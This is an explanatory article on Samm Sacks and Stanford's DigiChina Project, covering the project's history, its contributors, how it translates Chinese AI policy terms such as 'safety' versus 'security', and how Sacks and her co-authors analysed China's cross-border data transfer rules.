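# Samm Sacks and the DigiChina Project: Translating and Analyzing Chinese Technology Policy

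## What DigiChina is and what Samm Sacks does in it

The DigiChina Project is a network of specialists who translate Chinese technology policy documents into English and analyze them. Its subjects include cybersecurity, personal data and artificial intelligence. The project began in 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington, and now belongs to Stanford University. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy who reads and speaks Mandarin, has written and edited for the project, mainly on the rules that govern data.

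The Chinese government and the Communist Party publish a great deal about their plans for technology, but few of the people who make or study policy abroad can read it. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor in chief, discussed this problem in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election. He said that a reader of Chinese can find much in public about what the government is thinking and planning, although the political system is often opaque. He was responding to a claim he said was common in Washington, that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because it is all secret. He also hoped that translations would help people get past phrases such as "AI arms race" and "decoupling", which can lead people to prejudge the outcome of many separate developments.

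### The documents and the bodies that issue them

The English word "rules" can cover Chinese documents with very different legal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows only the national legislature and its Standing Committee to make laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, and its ministries and agencies issue departmental rules. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) ranks these three in that order, below the constitution. Plans, technical standards and speeches fall outside this ranking, but they make up much of what DigiChina's contributors read.

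| Document | Usual issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, but must yield to laws |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | Ministry or agency | Binding, but must yield to laws and regulations |
| Regulatory document, such as an opinion or notice | Ministry or agency | Not legally enforceable by itself |
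| Technical standard | Standards committee | Formally non-binding, though a regulation can give it force |
| Plan | Often the State Council | Sets goals for government; not legislation |
| Draft for comment | The body writing the rule | None yet; the text may change |
| Speech or official commentary | A leader or a Party journal | None; useful as evidence of priorities |

One of DigiChina's first articles, *China's Ambitious Rules to Secure 'Critical Information Infrastructure'* (2017), traced the question of who counted as an operator of such infrastructure through several of these levels. China's Cybersecurity Law put special duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure", meaning systems in sectors such as power, finance and transport. For example, they had to store certain data in mainland China and go through a security review when buying network equipment. The law did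 not rigorously define these operators. In July 2017 a draft regulation named more sectors, among them news media, healthcare and cloud computing, but left it to officials to identify the operators. It also referred to technical standards for guidance. Nearly a dozen of these appeared to be in preparation, some detailed enough to address how many users an operator would need to have. A company could not have told from the law alone whether it was covered, and even with all the documents, officials would have had wide discretion to decide.

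Drafts matter to foreign readers because the text can still change. The National People's Congress requires its Standing Committee to publish most draft laws for at least 30 days of public comment, and the committee generally discusses a bill at three meetings before voting.

Official commentary gives a different kind of early signal. A month before the October 2017 Party Congress, a team of analysts published *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace* (2017), a full translation of an article explaining Xi Jinping's strategic thinking on cyberspace in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal of theory. The article was not binding, but it came from a body under the country's main internet regulator.

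That regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees data and AI services. Its legal standing is unclear. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it began in 2011 as an office within the State Council's information office, set up to unify control over online content. Later laws added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its powers. In March 2018 the State Council issued a notice accompanying the Party's plan for restructuring Party and state bodies. The notice described the CAC as a single institution with two nameplates, one for the Party and one for the state, and listed it among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee.

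This matters for the table above because departmental rules are binding when State Council agencies issue them, and the CAC is formally not part of the State Council. The article therefore leaves open whether CAC rules are departmental rules or belong to some other category that Chinese law has yet to settle. Companies can hardly treat this question as a loophole. In July 2021 the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York. A year later it fined the company $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Even an exact translation of a CAC rule won't show a foreign reader how much weight the rule carries, which is a good reason to publish analysis alongside it.

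### From an informal group to Stanford

Webster recalled that the first participants worked at different think tanks, consultancies and universities, and collaborated informally before approaching New America. According to an announcement republished by DigiChina, the project "emerged organically" and first published in July 2017. That month Webster, Rogier Creemers and Paul Triolo translated the draft regulation on critical infrastructure. The translation appeared on Creemers's existing blog, China Copyright and Media, and is now in DigiChina's archive as *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2017). According to a note on it, DigiChina's editors have not checked the blog's translations or made them consistent with the project's own.

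In June 2018, DigiChina then received a $250,000 grant specifically for AI from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint program of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The initiative explained the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, arguing that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place without access to what Chinese sources say. By then, 12 scholars from 10 organizations had published through DigiChina, which had also released the first complete English translation of the New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council's 2017 plan for Chinese AI up to 2030.

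New America (2019) announced on June 6 of that year that it would run DigiChina with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance, which opened the same day. Ian Wallace, who directed the think tank's Cybersecurity Initiative, said the project needed a university partner to reach its potential. The Ford Foundation then gave the project a two-year grant to continue. Around the time of the 2020 interview, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center counted more than 40 contributors and more than 80 published translations and analyses.

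DigiChina began as a joint arrangement but later moved fully to Stanford. According to New America (2021), all new work has appeared there since March 2021, and Stanford republished the archive back to 2017 in October of that year. Editors now correct only the Stanford copies, so those are the ones to use when two versions of an old translation differ.

### Who does the work

Webster is central to the project. He worked as a journalist in Beijing, then ran unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts for Yale Law School from 2012 to 2017. *Graham Webster*, his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes him as a cofounder of DigiChina and its coordinating editor during the New America years.

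Creemers brought legal training and earlier translations to the project. He holds a doctorate in law and teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers* also lists him as a co-founder. His link to the Leiden Asia Centre, a research center at the university, gave the project a European partner whose staff and students contributed work.

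According to DigiChina's page *Paul Triolo*, Triolo started out as an engineer at a semiconductor testing firm, then spent more than 25 years in senior US government positions, where he analyzed China's rise as a technology power. He later joined the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. DGA Group's page *Paul Triolo* now lists him as a partner who advises companies on Chinese technology policy. ChinaFile listed him in 2018 as a non-resident fellow at New America.

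Besides these three, a looser group of professors, students, former officials and industry analysts contributes, many of them on time their employers pay for. This arrangement is cheap and brings in people who deal with Chinese rules for a living. It also means that some contributors, including Triolo, have clients with a stake in the policies they explain.

### Sacks's roles

Sacks likewise came to DigiChina from government and business. She studied Chinese literature at Brown University and international relations at Yale, and did research in Beijing as a Fulbright scholar. According to *Samm Sacks*, an early biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and then at the contractors Booz Allen Hamilton and Defense Group, where she advised the US government and large companies on Chinese science and technology. DigiChina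 adds that she was an analyst and Chinese linguist with the intelligence community. She later led Eurasia Group's analysis of China's technology sector, and then launched an industrial cybersecurity business for Siemens that focused on the energy sector in Japan, South Korea and China.

When DigiChina started, Sacks was a senior fellow at a different Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Samm Sacks* says that she led CSIS's "China Cyber Outlook", a study of China's system for governing information technology. It covered data flows, privacy and technical standards, which are also subjects DigiChina works on.

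Sacks's formal role grew in 2019. That February, Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019) announced in *DigiChina Digest* a new effort to chart Chinese data governance. It opened with a timeline of the rules, a translation of China's main privacy standard, and an essay on privacy by Sacks, by then a New America fellow, and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations. By May, a biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives named her as leader of the DigiChina Data Governance Project. The project covered privacy, the consequences of data rules for AI, and cross-border data transfer (sending data held in one country to a recipient in another), and it compared China's approach with those of Europe, the United States and other Asian countries. Asia Experts Forum's *Samm Sacks on Why Chinese Tech Companies Perform Poorly Abroad* instead describes her as head of another New America project,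 on data and great-power competition, and as a frequent contributor to DigiChina. DigiChina's own page lists her as a senior editor.

None of these biographies calls Sacks a founder, and the evidence from 2017 gives little reason to call her one. She is not among the translators of the July draft regulation. *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, from late that year, lists New America as an affiliation for each of her three co-authors, Triolo, Webster and Creemers, but lists only CSIS for Sacks.

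There is some evidence for counting Sacks as a founder. New America held a public event in October 2017 to present the translation effort, and its notice, reproduced in Domain Mondo's *Digital China* (2017), credited the launch to "a group of China cyber experts" and named Sacks as one of four speakers. The group formed so informally that it may never have had a fixed list of founders. But Stanford and Leiden do call Webster and Creemers founders, so it is safest to describe Sacks as an early collaborator who later led the data work and became a senior editor.

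It is less clear whether she still edits for the project. In April 2026, DigiChina's *People* page listed only Webster and Johanna Costigan, the editor-at-large. Lawfare's *Samm Sacks*, a biography online in June 2026, mentions her fellowships at New America and at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and a book in progress on data and US-China relations, but not DigiChina. Her page on the project's site still lists her as senior editor, but it may be out of date.

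### The project in 2026

DigiChina rarely publishes now. Its newsletter archive has six issues from late January to August 2023, two from 2024, and two from the first five months of 2025. Only one of the ten, on China's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI, leads with a translation. The others mostly announce essays, reports, and forums in which several specialists comment on one document.

In June 2026, the newest item on DigiChina's homepage was a December 16, 2025 report on China's open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The homepage shows only a selection of publications, so shorter pieces may have appeared since. The Ford Foundation remains the main funder.

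The project's description of itself has shifted in the same direction. Kooperation International's *DigiChina Portal der Stanford University zur Digitalisierung in China* preserves an older version, which described DigiChina as working "primarily through translating and analyzing Chinese-language sources" and named Leiden and New America as partners. By August 2026, DigiChina's About page listed "analysis, context, translation, and expert opinion" and named neither partner, though the homepage still had the older wording in June. The change in word order would mean little by itself, but it fits what the project has published since 2023.

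## How DigiChina translates and interprets China's AI documents

The New Generation AI Development Plan was one of DigiChina's first major translations. China's State Council completed the plan on July 8, 2017 and released it on July 20. DigiChina published its *Full Translation* (2017) on August 1. The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goal is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also covers healthcare, the courts, defense equipment and programming lessons in schools.

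Its translators were Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology. Samm Sacks was not among them. John Costello, a fellow at New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, commented on the translation before publication. The translators took responsibility for any remaining errors and gave an email address for corrections. They put words they had added for clarity in square brackets.

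The first version called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work, updated the email address, and kept the original PDF available. He changed nothing else, so the online text is still largely what the team produced in those 12 days.

DigiChina's 2018 grant announcement called the project's translation of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan the first complete one in English. Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo also translated the full plan, which the Foundation for Law and International Affairs published as *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Their document gives the date of the plan but not of the translation, so it doesn't show which translation came first.

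It is more useful as a check on the wording. DigiChina's team knew the Party's vocabulary better. They wrote of China's "two centennial goals", which are tied to the hundredth anniversaries of the Party and the People's Republic, while the foundation wrote of "two hundred years" goals. In a list of what a protection system needs, DigiChina has "management" and the foundation has "pipe", because the same Chinese character can mean either. But DigiChina's version also has awkward passages, including a sentence about monitoring "natural disasters, natural disasters, around the earthquake disaster", which is easier to follow in the foundation's version.

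### Three readings of one plan

The translators published three essays about what the plan meant on the day their translation appeared. In the first part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Creemers compared Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The top glass is the "dominant contradiction", the main tension of a historical period, which at the time was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Planners derive layers of smaller problems from it. Creemers thought the AI plan looked more like a wish list than a moon landing program, which has one clear goal, and that some phrases were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still expected considerable spending on the plan, but warned against seeing it as a bid for world domination. In his view, its drafters cared most about problems at home, such as the cost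 of healthcare in an aging country.

Triolo and Webster thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had driven the plan in order to stay relevant. The plan set up a new AI office inside the ministry and linked AI to nearly every other major science program. But private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers, so Triolo and Webster doubted that officials would lead Chinese AI in practice. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of a government plan. They also questioned what national leadership would mean, since a company with the best Chinese-language system might not be able to sell the same service in other languages.

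Kania took the plan's ambitions more literally. She thought China might surpass the United States in AI, and pointed to the detailed research agenda, the funding, and the efforts to recruit scientists and buy companies abroad. She gave the most attention to military use. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, advances in civilian AI would pass to the armed forces, which could use them in command decisions and equipment. She acknowledged that this would not be simple, and that China still lagged in chips and original research.

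The plan supports all these readings because it covers so much. Integrating military and civilian research is one of its six main tasks, so Kania had good reason to stress it. But the task takes up only one paragraph of a very long document, which fits Creemers's view that it was one goal among many. The plan's basic principles are also in tension, since one relies on the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces" on major projects, while another, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technology largely to companies.

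The translators mainly disagreed about which passages would lead to action, and no translation can settle that. Budgets and later policies are better evidence. *AI Policy and China*, DigiChina's 2019 special report, referred back to the three readings and suggested that even the plan's drafters might call their targets "educated guesses".

### Safety or security?

The translation soon drew criticism for how it handled *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". Safety usually concerns harm that a system may cause by itself, while security concerns protection against attackers and other threats. On August 10, 2017, fortyeridania (2017) posted *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, with a link to the essays, on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss the risks of AI. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, complained that the translators had always written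 "security" in the plan's section on supervising AI instead of deciding from the context, and posted a new translation of the section.

| Chinese | DigiChina | Wei Dai | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国家安全 | national security | national security | national security |
| 安全监管和评估体系 | security supervision and evaluation system | safety supervision and evaluation system | safety supervision and evaluation systems |
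| 安全防护体系 | security protection system | safety and security protection system | safety protection system |
| 安全可控 | secure and controllable | safe and controllable | safe |
| 安全认证 | security certification | safety certification | safety certification |

Wei Dai was right about most of this section. It covers secrecy and cybersecurity, but also tests for uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand what a system does), and supervision from an algorithm's design through its use. The foundation's translators also preferred "safety", although they were nearly as uniform in their choice as DigiChina. Even Triolo and Webster's essay mentioned "mechanisms for safety and supervision". The criticism doesn't apply to the whole translation, because DigiChina wrote of "safety risks" and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in the plan's opening part.

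The choice between "security" and "safety" matters to anyone studying how China approaches AI safety. If the translation uses "security" throughout, the section appears to describe a program for protecting the state and its computers. If it uses "safety", the section is evidence that in 2017 the State Council already intended to test and monitor AI systems for dangers the systems themselves pose. The second translation still supports only limited conclusions, because the section's stated short-term concern is employment, its long-term concern is social ethics, and it does not clearly mention AI escaping human control.

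DigiChina's translation of the plan lists "robot alienation and safety supervision" among the problems that countries should study together. When a commenter asked what "robot alienation" meant, Wei Dai explained that the Chinese term for alienation, 异化, combines characters for "different" or "abnormal" and "transform", and usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. The combination with "robot" hardly appeared online outside the plan. Wei Dai guessed that it meant robots developing alien or unaligned values, while a friend of the commenter thought of people losing their jobs to robots.

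The foundation's version also uses "robot alienation", but this only shows that both teams chose the usual dictionary equivalent. The phrase appears next to safety supervision, and the plan deals with job losses elsewhere, so the context slightly supports Wei Dai's guess. This is weak evidence for a claim about what the State Council feared in 2017, and a translator's note would have helped.

DigiChina continued to prefer "secure" for several years. In November 2018 it published a lecture that Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had given to senior legislators. The translation in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) uses the phrase "secure, controllable, and reliable". DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of draft rules on generative AI also uses "secure", in a requirement that companies provide "secure, stable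 and sustained services".

That August, DigiChina published a guest translation of a scholars' draft AI law, *Translation* (2023), that took a different approach. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, organized it. The translators explained in a note that they used "security" for matters such as cybersecurity, data security and social stability, "safety" for what scientists internationally call AI safety, and "safety/security" where both meanings seemed intended. The rule was Concordia's, since DigiChina did not edit the text, which still calls the 2017 plan the "Next Generation" plan. But by October 2025 DigiChina was also writing "safe/secure", which is clumsy but alerts readers to the ambiguity. Both 2023 translations also include the Chinese text, so readers of Chinese can judge for themselves.

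### From translations to forums and reports

DigiChina also began to publish more analysis that was not tied to a single new document. Fourteen specialists contributed to its October 2019 special report. According to DigiChina's list of articles, Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner wrote about China's continued technological dependencies, Benjamin Larsen about the companies chosen for a "national AI team", and Thomas Lehmann about plans for an AI cluster in Beijing. A second report, on ethics, governance and strategy, began to appear in February 2020.

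The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and DigiChina's newsletter announced a translation the next day. Seaton Huang, Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers translated the draft, and Webster edited the translation. The team also consulted China Law Translate's version during editing.

A week later, DigiChina published *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of short comments by specialists. The draft made companies responsible for everything their systems generated and required accurate training data. Toner expected the data requirement to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble large enough datasets. She also noticed that the draft's stated scope included research, although its detailed duties applied only to companies providing products and services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained that the CAC had moved so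 quickly by reusing tools from earlier rules, such as a system in which developers file details of their algorithms. The comments address the draft, which the government significantly revised before the rules took effect on August 15.

Scholars' drafts are even less certain to become law. In August 2023, DigiChina's *Forum* on the draft AI law examined a proposal from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The proposal would require a government permit for products on a "negative list" and only registration for others. Webster warned that a scholar at the same academy had led the drafting of a privacy law in 2005, and that little of that draft was visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

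The contributors to this forum drew different lessons from the draft. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who had helped edit the translation, saw the rules on human control and on foundation models (large models with many uses) as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were coming to agree about the risks of advanced AI. Johanna Costigan praised the draft for dealing with present problems rather than doomsday predictions. Mingli Shi doubted that the proposed National AI Office would end disputes between regulators unless it gained real powers and existing bodies lost some of theirs.

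### The work since 2025

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. DigiChina's contributors mostly worked from a translation of the official report that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had produced. DigiChina did not translate the report itself, but Webster added notes where the contributors' wording differed from CSET's. For example, CSET described the AI systems Xi wanted as "autonomously controllable", which could suggest machines that control themselves. DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous", because the Chinese phrase is about avoiding dependence on foreign technology.

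In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, published that May, eight specialists disagreed mainly about how much was new. Toner was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018 and noted that it mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Kristy Loke thought China was trying to compete by using AI across the economy, not by racing to AGI. Scott Singer gave more weight to Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which he called Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Zhou agreed that the language was stronger but thought it amplified existing policy without redirecting it.

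The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagreed about AGI, arguing that the Party's term "new generation AI" had included generalizable intelligence since 2017, so Xi could pursue AGI without using the word. This reading depends heavily on one broad phrase, but even a more specific term can be ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's latest five-year plan, Triolo wrote that the plan would explore "artificial general intelligence". Costigan translated the same goal as "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese term describes how widely a system can be used rather than whether it thinks like a human.

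Singer's emphasis on risk looks better justified now than it did in 2025. Xi referred to "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She was still unsure whether China's leaders shared the international AI safety community's concern about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

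DigiChina's *Lexicon* (October 2025) examined how Chinese writers refer to agentic AI, or systems that carry out tasks for a user. Some use *dàilǐ* (代理), which suggests a representative acting for someone else. Others use *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), an "intelligent entity", which puts more emphasis on the system as an actor. China had several terms in use and no settled definition. Existing rules on algorithms and generative AI covered some agents, but documents specifically about agents were mostly non-binding standards and reports.

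This soon changed when the CAC and two other agencies issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents on May 8, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes them as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject in their own right. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reported that they covered security, technical standards and adoption by industry. The lexicon entry is therefore out of date on how much policy exists, but less so on how binding it is, because opinions of this kind are not enforceable by themselves.

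In December 2025, DigiChina and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI jointly published *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong, et al., 2025), a brief on China's open-weight models. It covers the many Chinese developers that release their models besides DeepSeek, whose reasoning model had caused widespread surprise that January. The Decoder reported the brief's finding that 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were built on Chinese ones in September 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause. This gives some support both to Kania, who took the state's efforts seriously in 2017, and to Triolo and Webster, who expected progress to come mainly from companies.

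The brief also warned that official support might not last. That support was still in place in July 2026, when Xi restated China's commitment to open-source AI. But Kendra Schaefer noted in the July forum that the cost of training and the risks of more powerful models were making it harder for companies to keep releasing them. Arcesati mentioned press reports of possible limits on foreign access.

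Sacks had little visible part in DigiChina's AI work before that forum. She did not write for the 2019 report or the forums of August 2023, May 2025 and March 2026, and there is no evidence that she worked on the April 2023 forum, the lexicon entry or the open-weight brief. In July 2026 she contributed a report from the conference in Shanghai rather than an analysis of Xi's text. At smaller sessions on AI agents, she heard speakers discuss whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry ID cards from manufacture until they go out of use. The speakers also discussed a question close to her usual subject of data rules, namely what governments should do when agents need data but strain protections such as consent and minimization (the rule that companies should collect no more data than necessary).

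## How Sacks and her co-authors analyze China's data rules

Most of Sacks's work for DigiChina concerns three Chinese laws and the rules issued under them. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in mainland China, and to pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, regulates data handling on national security grounds and gives extra protection to important data. The Personal Information Protection Law, China's first comprehensive privacy law, has been in force since November 2021 and requires companies to get a person's separate consent before sending their data abroad.

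None of these laws defines "important data" precisely. The CAC's 2022 transfer rules describe it as data that may harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused, which could cover a great deal. The practical limits come from lower-level rules and standards, so Sacks and her co-authors mostly study those. They compare drafts with final texts, read what Chinese officials and scholars write about them, identify what different agencies and companies want, and list open questions.

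Sacks argued for this approach on the day the Cybersecurity Law took effect. The New York Times had warned that foreign companies knew very little about the law. In *China's Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, Sacks (2017) agreed that the law's language was vague, but thought the history of its passage showed more about how it would work than the text alone.

### The 2017 argument against worst-case readings

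New America's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017) is an early example of the method. Webster (2018) credits the piece to Sacks, Triolo and himself in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. They were responding to a September 25, 2017 filing at the World Trade Organization (WTO), in which the United States asked China to delay its planned rules on cross-border data transfer. The United States argued that the rules would affect foreign companies most, because these companies routinely send data back to headquarters.

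A research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, posted a Chinese translation of the filing on WeChat with a three-paragraph response. The institute said officials had already revised the drafts, partly to address the concerns of Chinese and foreign companies, but that "the controversy and compromise has not yet been resolved". It also expected "various stakeholders in the game" to keep interpreting the law in their own ways. Sacks, Triolo and Webster inferred that Chinese policymakers disagreed among themselves.

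The post is weak evidence for this because it did not say who disagreed, and the CAC, not the police ministry, was writing the main transfer rules. The CAC's drafts of those rules are better evidence. In April 2017 the CAC proposed that all personal information and important data stay in mainland China, although the law required this only of infrastructure operators. After companies objected, it dropped this requirement in a second draft in May and moved the compliance date from June 2017 to the end of 2018. A third draft in August removed a rule that transfers of 1,000 gigabytes would require a government assessment. But the CAC circulated the last two drafts privately, so most readers had to rely on the authors' account of them.

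The authors also found Chinese interests both for and against limiting data flows. Hong Yanqing, who helped lead work on the related technical standard, wrote that data flows were the norm and limits the exception, but he also called data a strategic national resource. A research center at the e-commerce company Alibaba argued that obstructing data flows would hurt Chinese internet companies abroad.

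Sacks and her co-authors therefore predicted that the final rules might be less severe than in the worst-case readings. They did not expect China to abandon the rules, and they thought any outcome would create new problems for foreign companies.

### How the forecast held up

The final transfer rules came five years later. Sacks had worked on a translation of the draft, which Creemers built on to translate the final version in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022). The 2022 Measures covered more than infrastructure operators. Any company needed a security assessment to export important data. It also needed one to export personal information if it handled data on more than 1 million people, or if, since January 1 of the previous year, it had exported personal information on 100,000 people or sensitive information, such as health records, on 10,000. The CAC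 had 45 working days to decide, or longer in complicated cases.

*Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking* (Sacks, Luo and Webster, 2024) reports that most applicants still had no approval after a year. In September 2023 the CAC proposed much looser rules, and on March 22, 2024 it put them into effect as the Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) cites Hong's view that Beijing was trying to "rebalance" its economic and security aims, a tension close to the one the 2017 essay had described.

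The forecast was therefore right about the direction, and the 2022 Measures did not revive the April 2017 requirement that everyone store such data in China. But the pessimists' predictions would have been more useful to a company waiting for approval in 2023, and the forecast was hard to refute because it gave no date and no measure of how heavy the burden would be. In late 2017, Triolo, Sacks and their colleagues made the more specific prediction that regulators lacked the staff to run so many reviews and risked gridlock, which describes the first year of the 2022 Measures well.

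### What "Moving Data, Moving Target" left open

The October 2024 essay examines the new Provisions in detail. Its co-author Krystal Chen Zeng is a researcher in Beijing for Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. The essay focuses on four uncertainties. As of 2026, some of them are much smaller than others.

The 2023 draft suggested that the government would tell companies if they held important data. Article 2 of the final text keeps this assurance, so a company need not apply for an assessment on that ground if no authority has notified it or published that its data is important. But just before this provision, the CAC added that data handlers "shall identify and declare important data in accordance with relevant provisions".

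A company could read Article 2 as requiring it to search its own data even when no official has contacted it, or as requiring nothing without a notice. The English text in Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) contains the same two sentences, so the ambiguity doesn't come from DigiChina's translation. Sacks and her colleagues doubted that the ambiguity was a mistake, because a State Council regulation that September repeated both ideas. They quoted Zhang Peng, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology policy and thought that security-minded officials worried about important data that no ministry had yet noticed.

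Practice has since moved toward the reading that favors companies. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, says that regulators must designate data as important before the duty applies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, also says that an exporter must know of the classification before it can apply for approval. But the guide calls the coverage of important data "spotty" and says that companies may export some by accident. It describes data on critical minerals or weak points in technology supply chains as highly likely to count, so Article 2 still poses more risk to a mining company than to a clothing retailer.

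Companies that do hold important data can often export it. By March 2025 the CAC had reviewed 44 applications involving such data and passed 37. Those 44 applications covered 509 items of data, and the CAC approved 325. Companies that hold important data must also carry out annual risk assessments. The CAC and two ministries issued detailed rules for these assessments in June 2026, and the rules took effect on August 20, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

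**Volume thresholds.** The Provisions raised the number of people whose data a company can export without approval, and shortened the period over which it must count them. The table shows the rules for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure. A standard contract binds the company and the foreign recipient to terms set by the CAC, and the company must file the contract with the CAC's local branch. An accredited agency issues certification.

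| People whose data the company sends abroad | 2022–2023 rules, counted from January 1 of the previous year | 2024 Provisions, counted from January 1 of the current year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000, non-sensitive | Standard contract or certification | No procedure |
| 100,000 to under 1 million, non-sensitive | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| 1 million or more, non-sensitive | Security assessment | Security assessment |
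| Under 10,000, sensitive | Standard contract or certification | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 or more, sensitive | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The essay's table mistakenly gives the range for a standard contract as 100,000 to 9,999,999 people, which overlaps with the range for a security assessment. The upper limit should be 999,999, because both the essay's text and Article 8 of the Provisions set it at under 1 million. The table also shows exports covering fewer than 100,000 people as needing no procedure under the old rules. By the time the Provisions replaced those rules, such exports generally needed a standard contract or certification, as the February 2024 study explains. The table also leaves out sensitive information and the old trigger for companies that handled data on more than 1 million people.

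Suppose a company holds no important data, handles data on fewer than 1 million people, and sends non-sensitive data on 70,000 new people abroad each year at a steady pace. The old count included the previous year's transfers, so the company would pass 100,000 people in early June of the second year and need a security assessment. Under the Provisions, the count resets every January 1, so the company never exceeds 70,000 and needs no procedure. Even if the Provisions had kept the two-year count, the company's total of 140,000 at the end of the second year would require only a standard contract or certification.

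Many companies do better than this example suggests because, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024) explains, they first subtract transfers that the Provisions exempt for other reasons, such as those needed to book a flight or manage staff across borders. But large companies gained little. About 1.09 billion people in China were online in 2024, so a popular service can easily reach 1 million users. The thresholds have lasted. The Beijing Municipal Government used the same 1 million figure in a May 2026 list for the car industry.

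**Free trade zones.** The Provisions let free trade zones, which have lighter rules for trade and investment, write "negative lists" of data that still needs a transfer procedure. All other data can leave the country freely. Some zones instead published positive lists, which exempt only the data they name. By October 2024, Tianjin and Beijing had negative lists, while Shanghai and Pingtan, in Fujian province, had positive ones. Beijing had also raised the volume limits for sensitive information in the retail and pharmaceutical industries.

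Sacks and colleagues asked how far a zone could depart from national policy and what a company would have to do to benefit. Registering a subsidiary in a zone might be easy, but moving a data center is not. The CAC has partly answered the second question. By June 2025, Morrison Foerster had counted negative lists from five zones, covering 17 sectors. The CAC had allowed zones to use one another's lists, and a pilot extended Beijing's list to companies registered anywhere in the city.

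Several exemptions apply only if a transfer is "necessary", and in the essay Sacks and her co-authors asked whether regulators would accept a company's own judgment of this. In 2025 the CAC published three batches of answers to common questions, which according to Conventus Law covered how to determine necessity, and it published more answers in January 2026. The CAC therefore still decides what counts as necessary, but companies know more about what it expects.

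The official results look permissive. Holly Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the CAC approved more than 90 percent of data exports in 2024. Most failures were due to missing consent, and only a few were due to insufficient necessity or security. These figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected to fail. Monthly applications for security assessments fell by about 60 percent after March 2024, and the average review took less than 30 working days.

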